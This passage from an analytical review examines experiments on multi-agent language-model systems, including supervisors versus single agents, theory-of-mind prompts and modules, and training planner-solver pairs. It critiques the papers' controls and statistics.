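Tasks with dependent steps can also benefit from a second agent if one worker carries out the whole sequence. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a planner and an executor that use the same model and tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding the planner raised the success rate by 6.8 points on ERPNext, a business platform where many tasks involve records that depend on one another. The paper suggests that exploring the system before acting revealed information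 that the single agent missed. On another platform, ServiceNow, the single agent did slightly better.

### How far errors grew

Kim and colleagues report that, compared with a single agent, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents, 7.8 in debates, 5.1 in hybrid groups and 4.4 under a supervisor. These factors are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how much more often the agents failed. It is odd that independent agents have the highest factor, since by the paper's count they had no coordination failures.

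The differences in failed tasks are far smaller. Kim and colleagues put the multi-agent failure rate at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Their overall success rates imply that independent agents failed 63.0 percent of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's 53.4 percent, while supervised groups failed 53.7 percent, or 1.01 times. In the regression, the larger factors had a significant effect on performance only in combination with the single agent's score.

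The error rates by type are better evidence that some checking took place. Agents omitted facts established earlier 8.3 percent of the time under a supervisor and 24.1 percent when they worked independently. For contradictions, the rates were 9.1 percent with a supervisor and 16.8 percent without one. Kim and colleagues credit the supervisor's cross-checks, but debate had nearly as low a rate of omissions (11.2 percent) and contradictions (11.5 percent), so catching these errors doesn't seem to require a supervisor.

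### Amazon's enterprise scenarios

Supervision looked much better in an earlier experiment by Shu and colleagues, which used 2024 models that are now outdated. Their team at Amazon, which was preparing the system for its customers, wrote the 90 scenarios itself, 30 each on travel planning, mortgages and software development. For each scenario, the team also listed statements that had to be true for the agents to succeed, for example that they had booked a certain flight and told the user about it. One language model played the user and another simulated the tools' results. GPT-4o then judged the statements, and a conversation counted as a success only if all of them were true.

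With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role, the supervised group succeeded in 27 of 30 scenarios in each field. A single agent with the same model succeeded in 18 travel, 24 mortgage and 16 software scenarios. The single agent had to choose among all the workers' tools, 52 of them in travel planning, and more often picked the wrong tool or invented details for it. Giving each worker a short list of tools may therefore have helped in itself.

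Shu and colleagues did not match the number of tokens used by the supervised group and the single agent. In the software scenarios, users waited an average of 169 seconds for a reply from the group and 53 seconds for a reply from the single agent, so the group probably did more work. The criteria could also have favoured the group, because the researchers wrote them for several agents and then replaced the workers' names to fit the single agent.

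To check GPT-4o's verdicts, human annotators judged 90 conversations without seeing the statements. Their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's on overall success in 87 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the field. But all these conversations came from supervised groups, so the check doesn't establish whether GPT-4o judged the single agent fairly. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) checks the final state of a simulated company's databases and applies fixed rules instead of using a model judge. It reports that current models still have trouble delegating work and passing on context.

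Shu and colleagues also tested a remedy for losses in handovers. Normally, a supervisor that passes code from one worker to another has to write it out again. In their system, the harness gives each block of code an identifier. The supervisor writes only the identifier, and the harness inserts the original code into the message. The success rate in the software scenarios rose from 73 to 90 percent (22 to 27 of 30). The workers received intact code, so the improvement did not require better judgement from the supervisor.

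### Teams that fail to use their best member

A supervisor could also help by relying on the agent that knows most. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied teams without a supervisor. Four agents of equal status discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

In one set of tasks, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a disaster, such as a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers gave one agent information from the experts' ranking. In the lunar task, the team's errors were 78.7 percent larger than those of the informed agent working alone. Telling the team which agent was informed did not help, as its errors were then 81.8 percent larger. These tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024.

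The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their expert because they compromised instead of deferring. In one discussion, the expert argued against moving a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent called the points valid but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better, although these are only correlations. Teams also fell further behind the expert as they grew from two to eight agents. Averaging opinions may, however, make a team less vulnerable to a member that deliberately gives bad advice.

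The other experiments used newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team | Team told who is best | Best single model | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
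| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams fall 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their best member. But these percentages compare the team with the scores in the last column, which assume that someone could always pick out an agent with the right answer. Compared with the best single model, the team was only 0.5 to 2 points worse on four benchmarks and 10.5 points worse on MATH-500. When the researchers told the team which agent was best for each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The researchers identified the best agent from the correct answers, which would not be available in practice.

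A supervisor could adopt an expert's answer outright instead of averaging it with the others, but it can also make poor use of a good worker. When Kim and colleagues put GPT-5 workers under the much weaker GPT-5 nano on BrowseComp-Plus, the success rate was 21 percent, compared with 34 percent when GPT-5 filled every role. With GPT-5 supervising GPT-5 nano workers, it was 19 percent.

### A single agent with the same tokens

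Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well on the same budget. Let *C* be everything a single agent can read, *M* the messages that other agents derive from it, and *Y* the right answer. Then *M* cannot contain more information about *Y* than *C* does:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

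Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent with access to *C* could write *M* itself and answer from that, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than that of an agent that sees only *M*.

The argument assumes that the agent uses *C* perfectly. Real models overlook relevant facts in long or confusing texts, and a group may then do better because each worker reads less. The theorem also covers only messages derived from *C*. Workers that search the web can bring in facts that are not in *C*, although a single agent with the same tools could look for them too.

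Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with several groups of agents on questions that require combining several facts. In one group, a planner divides the question into steps, workers solve them in order and another agent combines the results. All systems had the same budget of thinking tokens, which covers intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent over four models and two benchmarks, the planner's group 37.6 percent and a debate 38.0 percent. With only 100 tokens, the groups did better, but Tran and Kiela regard that budget as too small for useful reasoning.

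Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, scoring 60.0 percent alone and 66.0 percent in the planner's group on one benchmark with a budget of 500 tokens. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini did not follow the budget reliably and produced more visible reasoning over several calls than in one, so the group may have used more computation than the single model. None of these groups had a supervisor that could reject a worker's report, so the experiment tests the division of labour more than supervision.

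In *SwarmBench* (2026), a group with Claude Haiku 4.5 as supervisor beat a single Haiku 4.5 agent on three of four tasks. The single agent could keep reflecting and revising until it had spent as many dollars as the group, and it improved on most tasks. One explanation in the paper is that the supervisor could draw on the strengths of different models.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, the planner modestly improved results with weaker models, but the single agent was consistently more cost-effective. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares seven arrangements of agents on ten benchmarks using GPT-4.1, an older model. It reports gains on some tasks and losses on others, which it could not attribute to individual components.

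### More tokens, separate contexts or real checking

A supervised group can do better than a single agent because it uses more tokens, because each worker has its own short prompt, or because the supervisor finds errors. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

Researchers can test for the effect of extra tokens by giving the single agent the same token budget as the supervised group. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) sets out a careful way to do this for VAT questions. The researchers choose the supervised group for the comparison before seeing the main results, then adjust the single agent on separate practice cases until its token use is within 10 percent of the group's. If the group still does better, extra tokens don't fully explain its advantage, which could also come from separate contexts or from checking.

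To measure the effect of giving agents separate contexts, an experiment needs a control in which one model carries out all the same steps, including the checks, in a single conversation where it can see everything. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that one model can reproduce the behaviour of a group of copies if it receives the same instructions and visible text at each step. Any difference between the group and the single conversation must then come from what the agents can see rather than from how many agents there are.

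The effect of checking is the hardest to isolate. On Finance-Agent, independent agents raised the success rate from 34.9 to about 55 percent without anyone comparing their work, and a supervisor raised it to 63.1 percent. The additional eight points or so could come from checking, better planning or additional rounds.

A direct test would compare the usual supervisor with one that accepts everything, keeping the plan, the workers and the reports the same. Since rejected work also leads to extra attempts, a third group should have the same share of its reports sent back at random. Suppose workers are right 80 percent of the time, on a second attempt as well as a first. Sending back a random fifth of the reports leaves accuracy at 80 percent. Sending back only the fifth that are wrong, which would require the supervisor to recognise errors, raises it to 96 percent.

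None of the experiments described here removes only the supervisor's check. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) includes a version without the supervisor's decisions, but this version also replaces the group of workers on each subtask with a single worker. *A3D* (2026) comes closer by comparing four increasingly elaborate systems on one hardware design task, from a single agent to specialists with custom tools and verifier agents. A verifier examines each specialist's work and sends it back until it passes. According to the paper, verifiers catch subtle errors, such as incomplete code changes. However, they are extra agents that need extra calls, so their contribution is not the same as that of a supervisor's own check.

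The supervisor also needs evidence it can check. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), workers' reports contain a progress summary, a request and evidence from the tools they used. Removing any of these lowered the success rate, and removing the evidence lowered it most. This suggests that the supervisor used the evidence to judge the reports, although it may also have used it to plan the next step. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) describes a way to study the judgement separately. A verifier assesses a task once with only the worker's result and once with the worker's complete record restored. The work is the same both times, so the comparison can show whether access to the record changes the verdict.

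## Experiments with theory-of-mind prompts and modules

A supervisor usually learns what a worker has seen only from the worker's report. In a theory-of-mind setup, an agent instead tries to infer what another agent has seen from what it knows about that agent's situation and past behaviour.

### False beliefs and beliefs about beliefs

Psychologists often test theory of mind in children with the Sally–Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. A child who says "the box" has reported where the marble is, not where Sally thinks it is. If Anne had left the marble in the basket, children would give the same answer whether they reasoned about Sally's belief or only about the marble's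 location, so the test could not distinguish the two.

The child who answers correctly has made a first-order inference about what another person believes about the world. A second-order inference is about what one person thinks another person believes. Suppose Sally secretly watched through the window as Anne moved the marble. Sally knows that the marble is in the box, but Anne still thinks that Sally believes it is in the basket.

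Both kinds of inference can matter in the ticket-desk example. Agent A makes a first-order inference when it writes that B is unaware of the price rise. In a second-order inference, A would work out whether B knows that A has this information. If B does not know, it has no reason to ask A for it.

Researchers have built theory of mind into agents in several ways. The simplest is an instruction to consider what other agents know or will do. It is easy to add, but nothing checks whether the agent's guesses are right. Another method is a written record of beliefs, which the model updates in each round and the harness copies back into its prompt. The record preserves information that the agent would otherwise lose, but it also preserves any mistakes. A more elaborate method is a module that forms hypotheses about another agent and tests them against what that agent does. It can discard a wrong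 guess, but only after observing the other agent several times.

### A written record of beliefs

By 2023, leading models passed more than 90 percent of the written false-belief stories in some tests, but struggled with communication and second-order beliefs in others. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, therefore tested agents during a cooperative game, in which beliefs change from round to round. Bilal and colleagues cite this experiment in their introduction.

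Three agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, search five rooms for five bombs. Each bomb has a sequence of one to three colours, and the team has to apply wire cutters of those colours in the right order. Each agent has cutters in only two of the three colours, so it may need a teammate's help. It can see the contents of its own room and where its teammates are, but it learns what they have found only from their messages. The team has 30 rounds and earns ten points for each completed step of a sequence, up to 90 in total.

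The agents ran on early 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the scores are of historical interest. Each prompt contained the rules and the history of the last two rounds. In one condition, GPT-4 also kept a belief record listing the connections between rooms, the bombs' known locations and sequences, the teammates' positions and everyone's tools.

During the game, the researchers asked each agent three types of question: whether it knew something, such as the contents of a room; whether a teammate knew it; and whether a teammate was aware that the agent knew it. Human annotators marked the answers using the complete record of the game.

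| Team | Score | Rounds needed | Valid actions (%) | Own knowledge (%) | First-order questions (%) | Second-order questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5 | 79.0 | 41.9 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 with belief record | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 69.4 |

The belief record cut the number of rounds from 28.3 to 12.3 and halved the share of invalid actions. A team of agents trained on the game with 45 million steps of reinforcement learning needed 11.0 rounds, and a central planner with complete information needed 6.0. Li and colleagues ran only three trials per condition, but the reduction in rounds is large compared with the variation between trials.

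Without the record, agents tried to enter rooms that were not adjacent, searched for bombs the team had already defused and described sequences nobody had inspected. False information also spread through messages. In one case, Alpha announced that it was going to Room 8, which it could not reach. The researchers then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8. Alpha reasoned that Charlie might assume so from the message, but overlooked that Alpha itself had never entered the room.

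Despite the paper's title, the record held only the agent's own knowledge of the game. Li and colleagues suggest adding teammates' beliefs as a future extension. The simplest explanation for the faster play is therefore better memory, since an agent without the record lost everything older than two rounds. Memory could also explain the better answers about teammates, because an agent that remembers who has visited Room 5 can work out who knows what is in it. To separate theory of mind from memory, the researchers would have needed to compare this record with one that also listed each teammate's beliefs.

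### A module that tests its guesses

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built a module that explicitly models other agents. They tested it on four games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent scenarios by Leibo and colleagues. In one game, two players walk around a grid, collect resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors, and then fight a duel. The opponent is a program with a hidden strategy, such as always playing rock. The agent's prompt gives no information about which strategies the opponent may use.

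The module works as follows:

1. Propose. The model reads the history of past duels and its best hypotheses so far, then writes a new hypothesis about the opponent, such as "always plays rock".
2. Predict. It predicts the opponent's next move separately under the new hypothesis and under each of the best earlier ones, of which it keeps up to five.
3. Score. After the duel, each hypothesis receives a reward *r* of 1 if its prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong.
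4. Update. The software changes the value *V* of each hypothesis according to its reward.
5. Act. If at least one hypothesis has reached a value of 0.7, the agent bases its next plan on the one with the highest value. Otherwise it uses the newest hypothesis.

The update rule comes from psychological research on conditioning:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

The learning rate *α* is 0.3, so each result moves the value 30 percent of the way towards 1 or −1. If a hypothesis starts at 0 and predicts correctly every time, its value rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, passing the threshold on the fourth duel. One wrong prediction then reduces it to 0.23, and it needs three more correct predictions to pass the threshold again. Over many duels, a hypothesis that is right with probability *p* has an average value of 2*p* − 1, so it must be right 85 percent of the time to average 0.7. Because recent results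 count most, the agent can quickly abandon a hypothesis when the opponent changes its strategy.

Cross and colleagues also ran the same GPT-4 agent without the module. It still wrote a plan before acting, but it did not propose or test hypotheses about others. The table gives the average reward over all opponents, except for the cooking game, where it gives the reward with a skilled partner.

| Game | Without module | With module |
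|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors with two players | 12.8 | 44.9 |
| Rock, paper, scissors with eight players | −2.2 | 14.3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Cooking with a skilled partner | 402.9 | 628.3 |

The benefit depended on how easy the opponent was to exploit once the agent had identified its strategy. Against a program that always played paper, the module raised the average reward from 13.0 to 59.6. Against one that always chose the move that would have beaten the agent's previous move, the reward was 21.1 without the module and 23.2 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, an older system trained by reinforcement learning averaged about 49 and outscored the agent both with and without the module. Each result comes from only five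 episodes per opponent.

The module also uses more computation. An episode of the two-player game cost about $10 with it and $4 without it. Extra model calls could explain part of the gain, but other ablations suggest that testing the hypotheses mattered too. One version made separate calls to propose a hypothesis and plan a response, but did not score hypotheses or keep the good ones. With this version, GPT-4 identified the right strategy only some of the time. Adding the scores improved its results, and the biggest improvement came from keeping some earlier hypotheses rather than none.

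The cooking game also tested robustness to a faulty agent, because one of the partners did not help. An agent with this partner mostly had to do the whole job itself. The agent with the module for modelling its partner scored somewhat over 400 points, and the agent without it scored about 290. But Reflexion, which reviews its past performance and stores the feedback, scored just under 400 with no such module.

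The module makes the agent check its own guesses, which works because the opponent's next move provides evidence from outside the model. The software calculates the values from correct and incorrect predictions, not from the model's reports of its confidence, so the method does not require introspection.

### An instruction to think about others

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested a simple instruction in a guessing game played by GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many agents are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

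Agents do badly in this game when they all think alike. If the target is 63 and all ten agents guess 6, the total is 60, which is too low. If they all switch to 7, the total is 70, which is too high. They can reach 63 only if their guesses differ, for example if seven agents choose 6 and three choose 7.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- Plain. The prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the range that remains.
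- Persona. Each agent also receives a character with a name, an occupation and a personality.
- Theory of mind. Each agent receives a persona and an instruction to consider what others might guess, what roles they might be playing and how to complement them.

To find out what the instruction adds, the theory-of-mind condition has to be compared with the persona condition, since both use personas.

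One measure of coordination was how much the current guesses of three agents reveal about the group's error in the next round:

*I*₃ = *I*(*X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃; *V*)

Here *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃ are the agents' guesses, measured relative to an equal share of the target. *V* is the difference between the next total and the target, and *I* is mutual information, as before. Riedl calculated this quantity for every set of three agents, took the median for the group and subtracted the typical value after shuffling the rounds. A result above zero means the group's behaviour follows a pattern over time that shuffling destroys.

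This measure was close to zero in the plain and persona conditions and clearly positive with the theory-of-mind instruction. With that instruction, more groups also contained agents with consistently different habits, such as guessing high or low. Some agents explicitly reasoned about the others. One chose 8 because it would cover the lower part of the range if another agent picked 9 or 10.

Although the instruction changed how the agents behaved together, the groups' success rates with GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A group could behave predictably and still fail by repeating the same mistakes. Riedl also tested whether the instruction improved performance indirectly by increasing synergy, the information that agents' guesses provide only in combination. The estimated indirect effect was 3.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval that just reached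 zero.

The evidence that agents took on complementary roles also depends on the test. In one test of synergy between pairs of agents, the result was significant for 18 percent of groups with the theory-of-mind instruction, 37 percent of plain groups and 44 percent of persona groups. In a stricter version of the test, only the theory-of-mind condition passed.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table gives the percentage of groups that found the target.

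| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Personas raised the success rate of every model. Adding the theory-of-mind instruction raised it by two points for one model and lowered it for the other three. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that the instruction helped the groups succeed.

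Qwen3's agents often noticed that the group was swinging between too high and too low, and that other agents' guesses might be changing. But more reflection did not help because they had no way to find out what the others were doing, and some went over the same possibilities without ever settling on a guess. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering more than once.

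The theory-of-mind prompt directs agents' attention to other minds, but it also includes advice to adjust their guesses to complement the group, which helps in a game where identical guesses fail. A fairer control would be an instruction to depart from the midpoint in their own way, with no mention of what others think. If that produced the same pattern, the change would not require agents to model each other.

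### Theory of mind with a critic

Kostka and Chudziak (2025), in *Towards Cognitive Synergy in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether an agent responds better to other agents' arguments when it anticipates them, and whether a critic catches what the agent misses. They used one invented business decision, in which a technology company has $12 million to invest in edge computing, quantum computing and blockchain. Three GPT-4o agents discuss the options from technical, visionary and practical points of view. An orchestrator decides when to continue, and an integrator writes the recommendation.

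In the theory-of-mind condition, each agent first states what it expects a particular colleague to argue and then shapes its own contribution accordingly. The visionary, for example, might expect the practical agent to focus on the budget. The critic points out unsupported claims, contradictions and overlooked risks but makes no proposals. A language model judged the transcripts without being told which setup had produced them.

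| Setup | Argument quality (1–5) | Links between contributions (1–3) | Risks addressed (%) | Revisions per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.75 | 1.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Theory of mind | 3.15 | 2.63 | 22.50 | 1.00 |
| Critic | 3.00 | 2.38 | 26.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 3.43 | 2.50 | 48.75 | 1.75 |

Kostka and Chudziak's figures mostly show that theory of mind and the critic have separate effects that add up, although the paper concludes that the two mechanisms reinforce each other. The share of risks addressed rose by 22.5 points with theory of mind, by 26.25 points with the critic, and by exactly their sum, 48.75 points, with both. For argument quality, the separate gains add up to 0.65, and the combined gain was 0.68. Agents linked their contributions slightly less well with both mechanisms than with theory of mind alone. Only the number of revisions rose noticeably more than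 the separate effects would predict, at 1.75 rather than the expected 1.5.

The scores for theory of mind may also partly reflect compliance with the prompt. An agent that has to mention a colleague's likely argument will link its contributions to others' more often, whether or not it predicts the argument correctly. The judge could probably recognise such sentences even without knowing the setup. Kostka and Chudziak had no human ratings to check the judge against, and they used a single case with no correct answer, so they could not establish whether the recommendations were better.

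Of the measures used, the revisions most closely resemble reconsideration, because the judge counted only substantive changes of position in response to a counterargument or a new constraint. But as in a debate, what another agent had written prompted these changes. The experiment did not test whether the agents could accurately report why they had changed their minds.

### Separate modules for others' beliefs and one's own

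A later experiment used an objective score. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents supply a simulated city with food, medicine and security. Each agent could deliver only one of these, had limited carrying capacity and had to travel between connected districts. A district's health started at 100 and fell when supplies ran low. The score was the average health of the districts after up to seven turns per agent.

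The researchers could switch two modules on or off separately. In the theory-of-mind module, an agent writes down what it expects the other two to do, based on their roles and previous actions. In the internal-beliefs module, it writes down its understanding of the situation, such as where it is and what the districts need. Software translates these statements into formal logic and checks them for contradictions. If it finds one, the agent receives an explanation and has up to three attempts to revise its beliefs.

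The effects differed between the five models, all from before 2025. GPT-4o scored high with or without the modules, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed about as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both modules. Llama 3.1 8B did best with theory of mind alone and got worse when the researchers added internal beliefs. Correct predictions about other agents improved deliveries, while wrong ones sent agents to the wrong places. Kostka and Chudziak conclude that adding such mechanisms does not by itself improve coordination.

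That conclusion is sound, but the experiment does not clearly show which models benefit. Kostka and Chudziak write that stronger models sometimes predicted others well and weaker ones often did not, yet the clearest improvements were in two of the weaker models. GPT-4o and Claude may have had little room to improve because they already scored so well. The paper gives confidence intervals but no significance tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

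The logic check also cannot detect false beliefs that are consistent with each other. It can catch an agent that places itself in two districts at once, but not one that consistently believes a district has enough medicine when it has none.

### How far to follow a partner's reasoning

The results may also be mixed because an agent can think too much about its partner. Suppose agents A and B approach each other in a corridor and have to pass on different sides. A always walks on the north side and never thinks about B. B, who has also been walking on the north side, reasons that A will expect this and move to the south side, so B stays where it is and they collide. B has made a second-order inference about an agent that doesn't make even first-order ones. If B had expected A to continue as before, B would have moved to the south side.

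Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, report that mismatches in depth of reasoning between agents can impair coordination. Their agent estimates from earlier interactions how deeply its partner reasons, and uses this estimate to predict the partner's next action. They tested it on a repeated game with a table of payoffs, two navigation tasks and a cooking game.

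Like *Hypothetical Minds*, this approach uses past behaviour to improve predictions, but it estimates how deeply a partner reasons instead of describing the partner's strategy in words. It also suggests a weakness in fixed instructions like Riedl's, which direct every agent to think about the others but give no information about how deeply they reason. If all the agents follow the same instruction, each may adapt to others that are adapting at the same time.

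### From other minds to one's own

Bilal and colleagues expect theory-of-mind frameworks to make language models introspective, although most theory-of-mind prompts and modules direct an agent's attention to someone else. One argument for their expectation is that people use the same ability to understand others and themselves. *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent based on Theory of Mind in Guandan* (2024), a study of a cooperative card game, defines theory of mind as understanding and predicting the mental states "of themselves and others". The 2026 paper by Kostka and Chudziak uses a similar definition, but its system has a separate module for an agent's own beliefs.

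Practice at reasoning about other minds might improve an agent's descriptions of itself, but this would not establish introspection in the strict sense. An agent that can work out what Charlie believes from what Charlie has seen and done could apply the same method to its own history. It would then be learning about itself as an outside observer would, and could describe its beliefs correctly without any privileged access to them.

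The connection could also run the other way, if an agent predicts what a copy of itself will do by considering what it would do in the copy's place. But this only requires the agent to make a decision for the imagined situation, not to know or report how it reached that decision.

Of these experiments, only the bomb game by Li and colleagues included questions labelled as introspection. A typical question was whether the agent knew the colour sequence of a bomb. The annotators could mark the answer from the game's history, so another model with the same history could also have answered it. When the agent had the belief record, its prompt often contained the answer. The rise in accuracy from 80.0 to 97.2 percent therefore probably reflects better access to notes rather than to an internal state.

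The scores also provide some evidence against a single ability for reasoning about one's own knowledge and that of others. ChatGPT and GPT-4 without the record scored 79.0 and 80.0 percent on questions about their own knowledge, but 11.6 and 64.3 percent on second-order questions about teammates. If both kinds of question relied on the same ability, GPT-4 would probably have done noticeably better on both. However, this comparison covers only one pair of old models in three trials each, and the questions about others were harder.

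A better test would have agents predict something that isn't in their history, such as how they would respond to a slightly different prompt. Another model would try to predict the agent's response from the same history, and researchers would run the test with and without a theory-of-mind instruction. If the instruction increased the agent's advantage over the other model, that would be evidence that thinking about others had improved the agent's knowledge of itself.

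## Training models on debate or divided roles

Theory-of-mind instructions, debates and supervisors' orders don't change a model's weights, so the checking they cause may stop when they are removed. Training can have a lasting effect because it does change the weights. In a survey of reasoning agents, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that organise a model's work while it runs from methods that build successful strategies into its weights. If a model learns to check its work in a group and continues to do so alone, the model itself has changed, which would be closer to what Bilal and colleagues claim than a better group score would be.

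To find out, a researcher could train one copy of a model in a group and another alone, with the same questions and amount of computation, then test each by itself. Comparing the group-trained copy with an untrained model isn't enough, because practice on similar questions helps with or without a group.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and software gives each attempt a numerical reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-reward ones more likely.

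### A planner and a solver

*ReMA*, which Bilal and colleagues cite for a different experiment, divides the work between two agents. A high-level agent reads a question *x* and writes a plan *m*. A low-level agent reads the question and the plan and writes the answer *y*. The probability of a particular plan and answer is

*p*(*m*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*m* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *m*)

Suppose the planner writes a good plan half the time, and the solver is right 80 percent of the time with a good plan and 40 percent of the time with a bad one. The pair is then right 60 percent of the time. If the planner learns to write good plans 75 percent of the time, accuracy rises to 70 percent although the solver hasn't changed.

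In one of the paper's examples, the model has to count the points with whole-number coordinates strictly inside a rectangle that is 10 units wide and 8 high. Without a plan, it counts all 99 points including those on the edges, subtracts 40 for the edges because it counts the corners twice, and answers 59. With a plan to count only the coordinates between the edges, it multiplies 9 by 7 and gets the correct answer, 63.

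Wan and colleagues start with two copies of the same model, a planner and a solver, and alternate between them, training one while keeping the other fixed. The solver's reward is 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and −1 for a wrong answer in any other format. The planner's reward is the average correctness of the answers the solver gives using its plan, and it loses a point if it presents a final answer. In the main experiments, the planner writes one plan and never sees the solver's work, so it does less checking than the untrained supervisors described earlier.

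ReMA's two single-agent baselines also use reinforcement learning. One reasons straight to an answer, and the other writes a plan and then the answer in a single call. The second is the better comparison because it has the same two stages as ReMA but doesn't divide them between agents. If ReMA beat only the baseline that answers directly, the benefit could come from planning rather than from dividing the work between agents.

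The models trained on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and took seven mathematics tests. In a separate experiment, they learned to judge which of two responses to an instruction is better. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | Untrained | Trained to answer directly | Trained to plan and answer in one call | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 20.1 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
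| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| Judging, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4 | 67.4 | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| Judging, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 71.2 | 72.4 | 70.2 |

Wan and colleagues write that ReMA beats all baselines on average, but with Qwen it did worse than both trained baselines at judging. In the other four rows, it beat the model that plans in a single call by only one to two points. This lead varies much more across individual benchmarks, as the next table shows in percentage points.

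| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +1.0 | +4.6 | −2.0 |
| GSM8K | −0.3 | +1.9 | −1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | −3.3 | +6.7 | +10.0 |
| AMC 2023 | +10.0 | −10.0 | +5.0 |
| Gaokao 2023 | +5.2 | 0.0 | +2.9 |
| Minerva Math | −4.0 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| OlympiadBench | −0.4 | +3.9 | −1.5 |
| RewardBench (judging) | – | +2.6 | −3.0 |
| JudgeBench (judging) | – | 0.0 | −1.5 |

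The largest differences are on AIME and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 problems. With Qwen, ReMA's ten-point lead on AIME is three problems, and its five-point lead on AMC is two. Without these two tests, ReMA's average lead in mathematics is 2.7 points with Llama-3.1 but only 0.3 with Llama-3 and 0.2 with Qwen. ReMA also differs in more than its division of roles, since it has two separately trained sets of weights and went through a different amount of training.

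The paper's largest gain in judging, 8.5 points over the untrained Llama-3.1, comes from a looser data split, in which the same instruction could appear in both training and testing with different responses. On this split, ReMA beat the model that plans in a single call by 4.5 points with Llama-3.1 and 6.7 with Qwen. Repeated instructions may have inflated this lead, but they can't explain all of it, because ReMA also led by about three points on JudgeBench, which was not in the training data.

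### When the roles reverse

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the planner for consistency instead of correctness. The reward was the share of the solver's answers that matched the most common one. If three out of four answers are £40 and one is £39.60, the planner gets a reward of 0.75, even though £40 is wrong.

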